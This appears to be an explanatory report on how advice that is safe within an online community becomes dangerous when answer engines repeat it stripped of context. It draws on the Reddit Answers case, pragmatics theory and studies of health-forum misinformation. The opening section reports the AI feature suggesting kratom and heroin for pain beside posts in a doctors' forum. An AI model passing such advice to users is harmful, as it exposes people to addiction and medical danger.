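# How advice that is safe inside an online community becomes dangerous when an AI system repeats it to everyone

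## Why advice can be safe for one audience and dangerous for another

People who share a trade, an illness or a hobby exchange advice on online forums. Much of it is local advice, which is written for the members of one community and whose safety depends on what those members know, own or do. Search companies and AI companies now offer answer engines, which write their own replies, often from forum posts, instead of only listing links. Before a piece of advice reaches the reader, it can be separated from the audience, discussion, rules and source that limited its use. In this report, "detachment" means that separation.

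Reddit is an American site made up of thousands of forums run by volunteer moderators. In October 2025 its answer engine, Reddit Answers, placed unprompted links to "Related Answers" next to people's posts in the official app. On r/FamilyMedicine, a forum for doctors, a user found one titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids", which suggested kratom, as 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reported. Kratom is an extract from the leaves of a tree, and the US Food and Drug Administration warns consumers against it because of liver damage, seizures and addiction. The user then asked whether heroin had any medical use against pain. The reply, which Futurism's *Reddit’s AI Suggests That People Suffering Chronic Pain Try Opioids* printed, first described such use as controversial and strictly regulated. It then cited a Reddit user who said heroin had led to addiction,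 and quoted the same person: "Heroin, ironically, has saved my life in those instances."

Both recommendations came from posts by Reddit users. Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) quotes a health worker who tested the feature and followed its links. The first post linked from the answer about pain urged people to stop their prescribed medicines and take kratom. One answer about heroin warned of addiction and linked to crisis services, but another linked to a post that encouraged people to replace their prescriptions with heroin. The health worker did not name the threads, so outsiders cannot check how other members replied. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin for pain* also describes an answer about fever in newborns that mixed accurate steps with potentially dangerous ones, though nobody traced it to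 a post.

Moderators could not switch the feature off in their forums or flag a bad answer. The health worker worried most about the placement, because readers could easily mistake the answers for the view of the doctors' forum. The forum put a notice at the top of its page telling users to disregard anything from Reddit Answers. Reddit told 404 Media that it had changed the feature so that "Related Answers" on sensitive topics would no longer appear on the page of a post, and an administrator promised further adjustments. Reddit did not say whether the change affected what the system writes when somebody types in a question, though Futurism took the statement to mean that the system would stop weighing in on controversial topics. The company also said that Reddit Answers excludes private, quarantined and adult communities and "some mature topics", but the kratom and heroin posts had evidently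 passed these filters.

### What a post leaves unsaid

*Logic and Conversation*, by the philosopher H. P. Grice (1975), provides part of the explanation for such cases. It treats talk as a cooperative activity in which each side expects the other to follow certain maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, a contribution should be "as informative as is required (for the current purposes of the exchange)" and no more informative than that. Grice compares this to mending a car. If I need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, rather than two or six. He had some doubt about the second half of the maxim, because surplus information might merely waste time, but he saw that it can also mislead, since hearers look for a point in it. A plumber who reads "turn the water off first" in a colleague's message may wonder what is unusual about this job.

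How much information an exchange requires depends on common ground, which is what speaker and audience both know and know that they share. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) traces the term to Grice's 1967 lectures and formalizes the simplest version of the idea. A proposition is common belief in a group if everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. A speaker presupposes whatever she believes to be common belief, and she can be wrong. This sometimes happens on a forum because newcomers read it too, which is one reason forum advice also fails members.

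People cannot inspect each other's beliefs, so they estimate their common ground from evidence. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, name three sources of this evidence: membership of the same community, shared experiences, and taking part in the same conversation. Forum members share a community and many past conversations. Speakers fit their words to the estimate and, as Clark and Murphy put it, do not expect them to make sense to "just anyone". A speaker may start with "the woman who sold me a bottle of Chanel No. 5 this morning" and soon say only "the perfume lady". People who give directions in the street say more to someone who seems to be from out of town than to a local.

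A post on a plumbers' forum might read: "Kitchen tap dripping? It'll be the washer. Headgear off, new one on, don't gorilla it. Ten minutes."

| What the post says | What a plumber supplies |
|---|---|
| It'll be the washer | The tap is the older kind, which presses a rubber washer onto a metal seat. Many newer taps have ceramic discs and no washer. |
| Headgear off | The headgear is the valve under the handle. Before unscrewing it you shut off the water and open the tap to empty it. |
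| New one on | "One" means the washer, although the grammar points to the headgear. It has to match the old one in size. |
| Don't gorilla it | Tighten until snug, and hold the body of the tap still meanwhile. |
| Ten minutes | With the right spanner, the right washer and some practice. |
| (nothing) | If it still drips, the seat may have worn; come back and ask. |

The post meets Grice's standard of giving readers as much information as they need and no more. Its usual readers don't need anything in the right-hand column, but a stranger who follows the post exactly without that information will flood the kitchen.

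Readers can infer some of what a post leaves out from its wording. In Stalnaker's example, a woman says that she has to pick up her sister at the airport, and hearers who did not know she had a sister work out at once that she takes this for granted. Similarly, any reader can infer from "the washer" that the tap should have one, so the owner of a ceramic tap who finds none has a reason to stop. But no word in the post depends on the water supply being shut off, so neither a careful novice nor a summarising program can recover that step from the post alone. A language model that has learned from a great many plumbing manuals may well add the step, and the stranger is then better off with the answer engine than with the original post, but nothing in the post guarantees that the model will add it.

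Readers fill gaps quickly and do not always notice. Clark and Murphy describe an experiment in which people read that Marie took some picnic supplies out of the car, and then that the beer was warm. Understanding the second sentence took about a fifth of a second longer than when the first had mentioned beer, because readers had to infer that the supplies included beer. In related work, listeners often misremembered such inferences as things they had heard. Listeners are entitled to make these inferences because they believe the speaker chose words that they in particular could work out. Someone who asks an answer engine a question has good reason to believe this about the reply, even when it repeats advice that the plumber worded for other plumbers.

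A stranger who reads a community's advice is somewhat like a person overhearing a conversation. In experiments, people who overhear a conversation match the speaker's descriptions to abstract shapes less accurately than the speaker's partner, who can reply. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) count this difference among the confirmed predictions of this theory. Overhearers at least hear the whole conversation, while the user of an answer engine may get only a sentence or two of it, paraphrased.

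### How forum advice gets into an answer

Most answer engines that cite their sources use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they find relevant passages first and then write an answer from them. Usually, software splits pages into passages ahead of time and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar topics have similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way, picks the passages whose numbers are closest, and often combines this with a keyword search. It then gives the chosen passages to a language model, along with the question and some instructions, and the model writes a reply. Make Tech Easier's *Reddit Just Got Smarter* describes Reddit Answers as a tool of this general kind, which draws only on Reddit's posts and comments and uses Google's Gemini model to summarise them. According to Tech.co's *AI-Powered Chatbot ‘Reddit Answers’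 is Slowly Rolling Out*, Reddit promised summaries of relevant conversations with links to related communities. The method doesn't require a passage to come with the rest of its thread, so a three-line comment that is the closest match to a question can go into the model's input alone.

A model can also reproduce forum advice without looking anything up, because it learned from the text in training. The training program feeds the model text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. After training on an enormous collection of writing, the weights reflect the collection's patterns and much of its factual content, but they contain no file of posts by author and date. Developers then train the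 model further on examples and ratings of good answers. Forum text matters to developers, and Tech.co mentions a deal under which Reddit would share data with Google for training models. Advice generated from the weights comes without a link to its source, whereas the health worker could trace the kratom answer because it relied on retrieval.

### What goes missing on the way

The most obvious thing lost when advice leaves a community is what its readers already knew. The post never stated that knowledge, so even an exact copy can reach someone who lacks it. If the community does something risky, advice that makes its members safer can endanger someone else. Forums for people who use drugs offer harm reduction, which is help that makes a risky activity less dangerous for people who will do it anyway. Wang, Clarke and colleagues (2025) interviewed moderators of such forums on Reddit and describe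 their work as a form of public health intervention that requires expert judgement of risk. This kind of advice assumes the reader already uses the drug. Someone who asked an AI system about a sore back could read the same advice as a suggestion to start using it.

The conversation with the machine also gives the reader no sign that anything is missing. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) points out that people take a relevant reply as good evidence that they have been understood, and answer engines are very good at producing relevant replies. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* applies the same theory to voice assistants that give medical information: people assume mutual understanding until something shows them otherwise. A fluent reply about taps does not reveal a misunderstanding to someone who has never heard of a stopcock.

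A remark can also lose the signals that show how it was meant. Grice noticed that speakers sometimes break a maxim blatantly and rely on the hearer to see that they aren't serious or mean something else. Forum members can do this because other members know the poster or the running joke, or know that nobody there would follow the suggestion. In text the joke looks like any other sentence, which is how Google's search came to recommend glue on pizza in 2024. Engadget doubted that Reddit Answers could handle Reddit's snark and sarcasm. Jokes are only the most visible case. In the heroin remark, "ironically" marks some distance between the speaker and the claim, and "those instances" refers to something said earlier. The answer, as Futurism printed it, kept both expressions without the text that explains them, so a reader cannot tell which instances the person had in mind. It did keep the warning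 about addiction, so some qualifiers, the words that limit advice to certain people, conditions or degrees of certainty, can survive when others are lost.

Pointing words depend on shared knowledge even when the reader can see the previous sentence. In one of Clark and Murphy's examples, Anne says that Claude climbed the old clock tower and then waited for someone to rescue him, and Pierre says "I wonder why". If both know that Claude climbs the tower every week, Pierre is wondering why he waited. If both know that Claude is a parachutist who likes to land on tall buildings and wait for rescue, Pierre is wondering why he climbed. A program could copy both sentences exactly, and a reader who doesn't know Claude could still misunderstand what Pierre is asking.

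Third, advice loses its replies when an AI system repeats it. Clark and Brennan argue that a contribution to a conversation has two phases. The speaker presents some words, and the contribution is complete only once the partner has accepted them, perhaps after a query and a repair. In an exchange they quote, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says yes, and she then answers no. He had uttered a question, but he had not succeeded in asking it until her query was settled. The two need to understand each other only well enough for their current purposes, and speakers put up with imprecise wording because a partner can ask what they mean. On the plumbers' forum, the reply "is it a ceramic tap?" would be as much a part of the advice as the opening post. HealthUnlocked, a network of patient forums, tells its users in *Why was replying turned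 off?* that the real value of a post is often in the replies. It also lets administrators close the replies under an outdated post, so a lack of objections does not prove that members agreed. If an answer engine quotes the opening post but omits a correction from the replies, the advice can be wrong even if every quoted sentence is accurate.

On a forum, anyone who spots an error can also warn the others in the same place. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, Betty emails Fred and Barney separately with the same news. Both now know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she had emailed them together, the news would have become common ground between them. A forum post is like the joint email. An answer engine replies to each person separately, so a thousand people could get the same bad reply without any of them being able to warn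 the rest. In the Reddit case, the warning spread because the person who saw the answers went back to a forum and posted about them.

### Detachment, invention and advice that was wrong from the start

Harmful answers can also have causes other than detachment. A model can invent a step that nobody posted, or combine two posts into an instruction that neither gave. The original post can also be bad. TechSpot reported in June 2026 that spammers were filling Reddit with fake posts designed to appear in AI search results. A member who trusts one of these posts is no safer than a stranger. To tell the cases apart, one has to find the post, read it in its thread, and judge whether it would have harmed a member who followed it there. The tap post would not have, so when a stranger follows its advice and floods their kitchen, detachment is the cause.

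The Reddit case is a less clear example of safe advice becoming dangerous. The health worker found the kratom and heroin recommendations in the linked posts, so the AI system did not invent them. But a post that urges readers to drop their prescribed medicines is dangerous on any forum, and the Food and Drug Administration addresses its kratom warning to consumers in general. Other members may have objected in the thread, but no report mentions this. On the available evidence, the kratom answer looks mostly like bad advice that the system repeated accurately in a setting that made it look like medical guidance. The heroin answer is a better example of advice losing its context, because the system used a personal story, without its circumstances, to answer a medical question. Even here, the health worker read the linked post as encouragement. The advice about newborns cannot be classified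 because nobody has identified its source.

Whether a remedy could work depends on what caused the problem. If Reddit had removed dangerous posts from the material its answer engine searches, the kratom answer would have lost its source. But this would not have removed the tap post, because there is nothing wrong with that post.

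## How communities make advice safer for members, and how often they fail

The tap post works for plumbers because they know about stopcocks. Most forums also have readers who lack this kind of background knowledge, and the regulars know it. They tell newcomers to read a guide first, ask what illness or equipment somebody has, and object, often rudely, when another member's answer might hurt the person who asked. Researchers have described these habits closely on drug forums, whose members often can't or won't ask a doctor, but the descriptions don't show whether the habits work. Estimates of how much advice on health forums is bad range from one post in 460 to one statement in four, and part of that gap comes from how the researchers counted.

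### What newcomers have to learn first

Tighe, Dunn and colleagues (2017), in *Information sought, information shared*, read 134 threads with 1,716 posts from three Australian forums about steroids and other muscle-building drugs. Newcomers had to show some knowledge of the subject before experienced members would give them specific advice. Members told people who plainly hadn't understood the basics to "read the stickies", the guides pinned at the top of a forum. Some of these answers were angry, which the researchers attributed to frustration with newcomers who seemed not to care about their own safety.

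A pinned guide gives newcomers some of the knowledge that regulars share. Once everyone who asks has read it, the regulars can answer in two lines because they needn't repeat its warnings. These short answers depend on the guide, though their wording doesn't show it. Tighe and colleagues left the guides out of their data, so we can't tell from their study whether the guides were accurate or how many newcomers read them.

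The demands also apply only to people who post. Anyone could read the guides and arguments on these three forums without posting, and nobody would ask them anything. *Web-Based Forums for People Experiencing Substance Use or Gambling Disorders*, a review of earlier research, mentions that silent reading was common on Soberistas, a forum about alcohol.

Shared language also helps members decide whom to trust. For *Broscience*, Bilgrei (2018) interviewed members of two Norwegian drug forums about how they judge each other's claims. "Broscience" is slang for the drug knowledge that users produce themselves. Bilgrei points to the forums' slang and to the shared stories and boundaries that made members feel part of one trustworthy group. Slang is a reasonable clue to whether someone has been around for a while but a poor clue to whether they are right, and the interviews did not measure how often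 members judged correctly.

### Fitting the answer to the asker

Soussan and Kjellgren (2014), in *Harm reduction and knowledge exchange*, analysed 13,082 posts in 60 threads about new synthetic drugs on three international forums. People asked for dose recommendations that allowed for their previous experience, body weight and tolerance (how used to the drug their bodies were). Replies addressed the situation each person had described. "I advise you not to take it under those circumstances," one member wrote. A reader who hadn't seen the question might conclude that the drug is fine in all other circumstances.

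Tighe and colleagues quote an argument that broke out when one member overlooked the asker's history. One member questioned the logic of a plan to raise the dose and add a new drug. Another defended the new drug, saying that users can build up tolerance to the old one. "You're kidding," the first replied, adding, "It's his second course. Read the post." A course is one period of steroid use, so the asker was still almost a beginner. The defender replied that they had taken five different drugs over five courses. A third member agreed with the objector and told the asker to stay with the one drug.

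The defender may have been right about tolerance in someone who had done five courses, but it was a mistake to offer that advice to a man on his second. Advice can therefore reach the wrong person even within the forum. Here another member caught the mistake because the asker's history was in the opening post, where everyone could check it. But the objector did not tell the asker to stop taking steroids, and was even willing to consider a higher dose. Tighe and colleagues did not test whether anything in these threads was medically accurate, so we can say at most that the asker probably left with a less risky plan than the one he brought.

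### Telling a story instead of giving an instruction

Patients often advise each other by describing what they did themselves. *Managing the Personal Side of Health* (Hartzler and Pratt, 2011) compared a message board where health professionals answer questions with three where people with breast cancer help each other. On the patients' boards, 444 of 1,084 recommendations were stories ("when I was in your situation, I...") and 503 were instructions ("you should..."), while the rest pointed to websites, articles and other resources. None of the 349 recommendations on the professionals' board was a story.

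When members give advice as a personal story, they limit the claim to one person and often include details that let readers judge how much that person resembles them. One patient said that looking at photographs of other women's results had helped her when she was choosing between two operations. Readers who would find such pictures upsetting can ignore the suggestion. On the steroid forums, a member whose testosterone was low again a year after coming off the drugs wrote "I'm not saying this is your case" before warning that anyone who starts may be making a long-term commitment.

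True stories can still mislead. Someone who takes a useless remedy and then recovers can report both facts accurately, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the remedy worked.

Other qualifiers set conditions. One member of the steroid forums approved a plan provided that the drugs were of good quality and the asker had blood tests. Askers know whether they have had a blood test, but the quality of an illegal drug is much harder to establish. *A focused netnographic study* (Frude, McKay and Dunn, 2020) describes how forum members tried to spot counterfeit steroids. They tasted the product, scratched at the printed expiry date, or asked experienced members to look at the packaging. One member with a reputation for expertise began his verdict with "I say this as a complete guess". Manufacturers' serial numbers aren't reliable proof either, because counterfeiters copy them. A member could follow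 the advice carefully and still be wrong about whether the drugs were of good quality.

### Trusted members, objections, votes and moderators

When members of the steroid forums disagreed, they often tagged someone they trusted. One asked a respected member to "tell this bloke why he shouldn't be using insulin like he is". Both new and established members deferred to these people. The weakness of this practice is in how people earn their standing. Tighe and colleagues note that a member may rank highly just for posting often, and they cite earlier research suggesting that bodybuilding forums give more weight to what muscular members say.

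Members can also compare the replies they get. In *You get to know the people*, which draws on interviews with health forum users, a man with type 1 diabetes says that if four or five people say a similar thing, "you might give it a go". This is sensible if each of them has tried it, but their agreement adds very little if they all got the idea from the same old post. A thread doesn't always show which is the case.

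The most visible safeguard is probably members contradicting bad advice. The review of addiction forums mentions a user who suggested taking one drug to help give up another, and someone else soon warned, "be careful with rubbish advice." On the forums that Soussan and Kjellgren studied, the first people to try a new drug reported side effects and bad batches, and later users added their own warnings. These warnings could come early, since by the researchers' dates at least 22 of 30 substances had a forum thread before the first report to the European Union's drug monitoring agency. But hardly anyone had studied such new drugs, so Soussan and Kjellgren could not say how accurate individual posts were. They had more confidence in the way members kept refining earlier posts.

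Some sites also let readers vote on answers. Treadgold, Coulson and colleagues (2025), in *Quality and Misinformation About Health Conditions in Online Peer Support Groups*, explain that Reddit's readers can move good answers to the top of a thread and bad ones down, but they do not say how often readers vote for accuracy rather than wit or popularity. Moderators can do more, since they can delete a post or ban its author, but their effect is hard to see from outside. Nine of the 14 papers in the review of addiction forums covered moderated forums, but it remained unclear how actively the moderators dealt with misinformation. The papers described them as offering support and feedback or removing spam.

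Most of this evidence comes from forums where safeguards would be expected to work fairly well. Tighe et al. and Frude et al. included only moderated forums that showed some concern for health. Soussan and Kjellgren chose the threads with the most posts, where members have the most chances to object to an error. They found little praise of recklessness, but acknowledge earlier research in which drug users online sought out danger and played down harm reduction. Large general sites such as Reddit, the only source Reddit Answers draws on, may do worse than specialist ones. *Community and practice in two generations of online illicit drugs discussions* (2021), a University of Manchester thesis, concludes that drug discussion on Reddit has only a limited capacity to develop and spread safer practices, compared with older specialist forums.

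### How much of the advice is wrong

The most encouraging result comes from an unmoderated email list for people affected by breast cancer, which had about 500 participants. Esquivel, Meric-Bernstam and Bernstam (2006), in *Accuracy and self correction of information*, reviewed all 4,600 messages posted to it between 1 January and 23 April 2005. A general practitioner picked out 32 statements that might be false or misleading, and a general internist and a breast cancer surgeon checked them against the medical literature. They confirmed that ten were false or misleading, or 0.22% of the messages. Other participants corrected seven of the ten, taking four hours and 33 minutes on average and nine hours and nine minutes at most.

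Esquivel and colleagues concluded that the internet can police itself, but their figures are less certain than that suggests. Only one reviewer searched for possible errors, so the others never saw any that he missed. The reviewers also ignored any statement phrased as a question or an opinion. This is defensible, but "I believe this herb shrinks tumours" would not have counted as an error, and members of patient forums phrase much of their advice this way. The sample was also small. With seven of ten errors corrected, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true correction rate runs from about 35% to 93%.

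The study also found that frequent posters made errors as well as correcting them, which matters to anyone who tends to trust them. The people who made or corrected the errors ranked, on average, in the top 1.6% for activity over the list's history. Three of the six who corrected others had posted errors themselves.

Dhatariya (2006), a consultant endocrinologist, objected within weeks in a BMJ letter, *Policing of information from internet breast cancer list*. Dhatariya argued that breast cancer is common and widely covered online and in the media, while a "vast amount of ignorance remains" about rarer diseases. Dhatariya admits that this is based on personal experience, but the reasoning is sound. An error gets corrected only if somebody who knows better reads it in time, and a forum for a rare disease has fewer such people. Esquivel and colleagues themselves mention an epilepsy forum where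 about 6% of posts were objectively inaccurate, and an older mailing list about hand and arm pain whose members rarely questioned each other's conclusions.

A more recent study, *The “Loci” of Misinformation and Its Correction* (Bizzotto, Schulz and de Bruijn, 2023), found much worse results in two Italian Facebook groups about mental health. It sampled two threads per group for every month from January 2019 to December 2021, a total of 144 threads with 1,534 statements. Two psychologists found misinformation in 401 statements (26.1%), spread across 113 threads. Members or moderators corrected it in 29 of those threads. It went uncorrected in the other 84, or 58.3% of all threads sampled.

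The researchers count more than false claims as misinformation. The largest category, with 225 of the 401 statements, is what they call context misinformation, in which the speaker lacks the knowledge or the standing to draw the conclusion. In their example, one member suggests that another may have symptoms of an anxiety disorder. The suggestion could be correct, but the psychologists objected to a lay person making it about someone they had never examined. That is a real risk, but a different one from stating a falsehood. Claims without scientific support, such as recommending herbs for psychiatric symptoms, made up 118 statements, or 7.7% of everything the psychologists read. That share is close to the figure for the epilepsy forum. Most of the remaining statements were requests for help that rested on a wrong assumption.

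One of the two groups had expert leaders and the other had peers in charge. The expert-led group did better on each of these measures:

| | Peer-led group | Expert-led group |
|---|---|---|
| Statements with misinformation | 224 of 692 (32.4%) | 177 of 842 (21.0%) |
| Threads with misinformation that somebody corrected | 10 of 60 (17%) | 19 of 53 (36%) |
| Opening posts with a wrong assumption that somebody corrected | 9 of 28 (32%) | 11 of 17 (65%) |

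The study compared only one group of each kind, so nobody can tell whether the experts made the difference. The expert-led group was also twice as large and may have attracted different people. The moderators were not reliable sources either, since 15 of their 61 statements contained misinformation, practically the same rate as among ordinary members. They corrected others more often, in 18% of their statements against 4.9% for members, but they wrote so little that members still supplied 72 of the 83 corrections. The researchers could only read what moderators had not deleted, so these numbers, including the 26.1%, describe what a later visitor would find.

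Some advice can't be judged without knowing whom it is for. *Quality of Medical Advice Provided Between Members of a Web-Based Message Board* (Knoepke, Slack and colleagues, 2018) examined two years of discussions among people with implanted defibrillators, devices that shock the heart back into rhythm, and found 82 pieces of medical advice. A heart specialist and the lead researcher judged 50% of these generally appropriate, 24% inappropriate for most patients and 6% controversial. The remaining 20% lacked the context needed to support them, typically because they were true only for some patients. For example, one member assured another that the implant "does not limit you to 80 bpm", but that depends on how a technician has programmed the device. This last group comes closest to local advice as defined earlier, and the missing context was a problem even between fellow patients.

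Reviews of the wider literature don't support the premise that forum advice is safe for members. Treadgold and colleagues screened the titles and abstracts of 2,898 records and kept 14 articles, which together reported more poor information than good. Studies of heart failure and sickle cell disease found poor information, while studies of endometriosis and glaucoma found little misinformation. The balance partly reflects what researchers looked for, since five of the 14 articles dealt only with misinformation. *Analysis of Answers to Queries among Anonymous Users with Gastroenterological Problems* found that a substantial number of answers on one forum were potentially harmful. Members sometimes disregarded symptoms that can indicate a life-threatening disease, though the researchers could not find out what the askers did next.

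### Why a post and its thread can deserve different marks

For *The quality and scope of health information on online drug platforms*, Siuda and Matuszewski (2026) downloaded nearly 1.8 million posts from Hyperreal, the biggest Polish forum about drugs. Software identified 159,145 that discussed drugs in a medical context. The researchers selected 25 of these to cover a range of topics, and four psychiatrists scored each post on 13 questions, from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes". The average total was 35.67 out of 65. The posts did fairly well on agreement with medical knowledge (3.55). They scored lowest for encouraging readers to consult a specialist (1.95) and for information about differences in dosage (1.99). They scored 2.18 for taking into account that people react differently to a drug.

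By these ratings, members get the facts roughly right but leave out what would keep a particular reader safe. However, the psychiatrists rated single posts from longer discussions, and the researchers did not analyse how members responded to each other. A member who answers somebody with a known history has no reason to explain how the dose would differ for other people, and another member may have told the asker to see a doctor two posts earlier. The steroid argument shows how misleading such a score can be. "It's his second course. Read the post" protected the asker, but it would score terribly on the questionnaire because it contains no pharmacology, safety guidelines or referral.

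A thread that contains a sound answer can also mislead the asker. If three members confidently contradict that answer, the asker may well follow them. In the Facebook groups, misinformation in a later comment was less likely to be corrected than misinformation in the opening post, perhaps because fewer people noticed it. Drug forums, at least, may deserve low ratings for referral even when whole threads are judged. Tighe and colleagues praise members for sending each other to doctors and other services, but found such advice in only a small number of threads.

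Judging how safe a thread is requires reading all of it. For *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016) chose 25 threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox from Reddit, the British parents' site Mumsnet and the health site Patient. They asked eight doctors and nine people without medical training to read the threads in full, opening them as any visitor would. The readers rated each thread's accuracy, completeness, good sense and usefulness, and whether a reader would act appropriately. Total scores could range from 5, the best, to 25. Of 78 complete assessments, 63 totalled 15 points or fewer, and three totalled more than 20.

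In one thread, a mother asked whether her five-month-old was too young to be deliberately exposed to chickenpox. Some parents saw little harm in it, but several others told her not to do it. The relaxed replies would have counted as dangerous advice if rated individually. By the end, the mother had gathered that the best age was considerably older, and the researchers inferred that the warnings had persuaded her. In another badly rated thread, a parent posted a photograph of a child's spots and later reported having gone to the doctor, as some replies had urged.

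These two outcomes are encouraging, but whole-thread ratings are rather subjective. The assessors' totals for the chickenpox exposure thread ranged from 10 to 23. They disagreed more about what a reader would do than about whether the information was accurate. The sample was small, and the researchers chose the threads themselves. The only evidence of what anyone did with the advice came from the asker's follow-up posts, and most people who read a thread never post a follow-up.

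The two methods suit different readers. A member who follows a discussion to the end gets something like what Cole and colleagues assessed, while someone who receives a single passage from it is closer to the position of the Polish psychiatrists. None of these researchers assessed the same advice both alone and in its thread, which would have shown how much safety the rest of the thread adds.

### What the counts have in common

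The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| Study | Material | What the assessors looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esquivel and colleagues | 4,600 messages on a breast cancer list, 2005 | False or misleading statements, except opinions and questions | 0.22% of messages |
| Bizzotto and colleagues | 1,534 statements in two mental health groups, 2019–2021 | Unsupported claims, conclusions beyond the speaker's competence, wrong assumptions, wrong terms | 26.1% of statements |
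| Knoepke and colleagues | 82 pieces of advice on a defibrillator board, 2015–2016 | Whether the advice suits most patients | 50% generally appropriate |
| Cole and colleagues | 25 whole threads about three conditions, selected in 2015 | Quality and likely effect on the reader | 81% of assessments in the better two of four bands |
| Siuda and Matuszewski | 25 single posts from a drug forum, downloaded in 2023 | Accuracy, safety information, objectivity, referral | 35.67 of 65 points |

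The choice of denominator alone can greatly change a misinformation rate. Esquivel and colleagues divided by all messages, including simple thank-yous that contain no medical claims. Knoepke and colleagues divided by pieces of medical advice. In the Facebook study, misinformation appeared in 9.2% of statements that offered emotional support, 44.7% of those that explained how to do something, and more than half of those that stated facts. A group that spends more time on comfort will therefore have a lower overall rate, even if its medical advice is just as bad.

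Counted by thread, misinformation appeared in 113 of the 144 Facebook threads (78%), while the ten errors on the breast cancer list can have affected at most ten of its 1,378 threads (less than 1%). The Facebook threads were longer, averaging almost 11 statements compared with just over three messages, so each had more chances to contain an error. But differences in length and definitions don't seem enough to explain a gap this large. Even if one counts only the Facebook claims without scientific support, the rate is still about 35 times that of the breast cancer list.

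The topic probably explains some of the remaining difference between the two figures. People with breast cancer can often check a claim against a pathology report or an established treatment, whereas much of the discussion in a mental health group is about how to interpret someone's feelings. The 14 to 16 years between the two samples also matter. Members joined the email list by writing to its administrators and then received every message, including any errors, whereas a comment far down a Facebook thread is seen only by people who scroll to it. The Italian sample also covers the first two years of the pandemic. No study has varied one of these factors while keeping the others constant, so the two figures don't show that forums have gotten worse since 2005.

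Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, and two studies show a similar pattern. Knoepke and colleagues found that more specific advice tended to be worse. Members explained well what a defibrillator is, but gave poor advice about starting or stopping particular medicines. They also made surgery sound safer than it is and electric razors more dangerous. In the Facebook groups, misinformation was more common when a statement about treatment mentioned interrupting it (46.2% against 29.4%) or its side effects (41.3% against 29.7%). On these subjects, the right answer depends heavily on the individual patient, and a mistake can do serious damage.

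Forum advice is thus often unsafe for members too, especially detailed advice about treatment. The number of people it has hurt is unknown, because these studies rated posts and did not follow readers. Cole and colleagues point out that earlier reviews found few documented cases of harm. Readers who get a post without its replies are worse off still. On the breast cancer list, replies corrected seven of the ten errors, so someone who received only the faulty messages would have met ten uncorrected errors, compared with three for a member who read every thread to its end.

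## Context collapse and contextual integrity applied to advice

Members of the breast cancer email list knew roughly who would read their messages, because everyone on it had asked to join. Someone who posts on an open forum today doesn't know whether the readers will be a dozen regulars, a stranger who arrives from a search engine, or a program that uses one sentence of the post in an answer.

Two theories describe what can go wrong when words reach people the writer did not have in mind. Context collapse happens when separate audiences merge into one, so a speaker can no longer fit a message to each. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that an information flow is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting it comes from. The idea of context collapse came from research on television and social media, and contextual integrity came from worries about surveillance.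 Neither is a theory of advice, so both need some adapting before they apply to advice posted in an online community.

### Speakers who cannot keep their audiences apart

In *No Sense of Place* (1985), Joshua Meyrowitz argued that electronic media such as television and radio had merged social situations that used to be separate. One of his examples was Stokely Carmichael, a Black Power advocate who usually spoke in one style to black audiences and in another to white ones. On television he faced both audiences at once and had to choose one style. He chose the one he used with black audiences, which alienated white viewers.

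The researcher danah boyd wrote about "collapsed contexts" in a 2002 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She soon applied the idea to Friendster, an early social network where gay men, computer enthusiasts and Burning Man regulars realised that they were all using the same site. In *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, Marwick and boyd (2010) asked Twitter users whom they imagined reading their tweets. They sent the question to their own followers, many of whom passed it on, and to a sample of accounts from the public timeline, the 249 individuals among the 300 most-followed accounts, and some users with between 1,000 and 15,000 followers. They received 226 responses from 181 people. They did not aim for a representative sample and don't know how many people saw the question, so the responses illustrate the kinds of audience people imagine but can't be used to estimate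 how common each kind is.

Some respondents said they wrote for friends or fans, and some only for themselves. Several pictured an ideal reader much like them, such as "a fellow nerd". Others worried about what Marwick and boyd call the "nightmare reader", typically a parent, partner or boss, and avoided any subject this person might object to. One was willing to tweet "anything I would say in a lobby".

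The concept of an ideal reader fits forum advice very well. The plumber who wrote "headgear off" pictured another plumber, so the post doesn't mention the water supply. The concept of a nightmare reader fits less well. On Twitter, the nightmare reader is someone who could hurt the writer, so the writer has a good reason to keep them in mind. For a person giving advice, the worst reader is a novice who follows the post exactly and gets hurt, and the writer will probably never hear about it. Marwick and boyd studied how people manage the impression they make, so we can't infer from their study how people write when someone else is in danger. Writing for the nightmare reader would also drive other plumbers away, because a post that allowed for the least competent person imaginable would become a manual.

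In a 2014 article, Davis and Jurgenson distinguish context collusion, in which audiences are merged intentionally, from context collision, in which they merge unintentionally. *Social Media Context Collapse*, a later study that applies the distinction to people's working lives, calls the conditions under which collapse occurs "empirically neglected". Whether an answer engine produces a collusion or a collision depends on whose intentions we consider. Reddit built Reddit Answers to bring posts from many communities to anyone with a question, so for the company the merging is deliberate. The member who posted about heroin presumably didn't intend to address doctors, so for that member it looks like a collision.

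An older precedent is the essay *Forced Context Collapse or The Right to Hide in Plain Sight*, which objects to journalists building stories from public tweets. The essay accepts that a tweet from an unlocked account will travel beyond that account's followers, but still finds the practice problematic. The word "forced" in the title points to a third party who merges the contexts, as a company does when it extracts forum posts.

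Forums already had mixed audiences before AI arrived. On the steroid forums, regulars, beginners and silent readers all looked at the same threads. This supports Szabla and Blommaert, who studied Polish communities in Belgium and the Netherlands and question the assumption that people in earlier times always communicated with a clear audience in a clear situation.

### What an answer engine adds

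A forum writer can at least imagine strangers reading the thread and add a line for them. Those strangers see the forum's name, the question, the date and usually the replies, so they have a fair chance of noticing that the advice was meant for somebody else.

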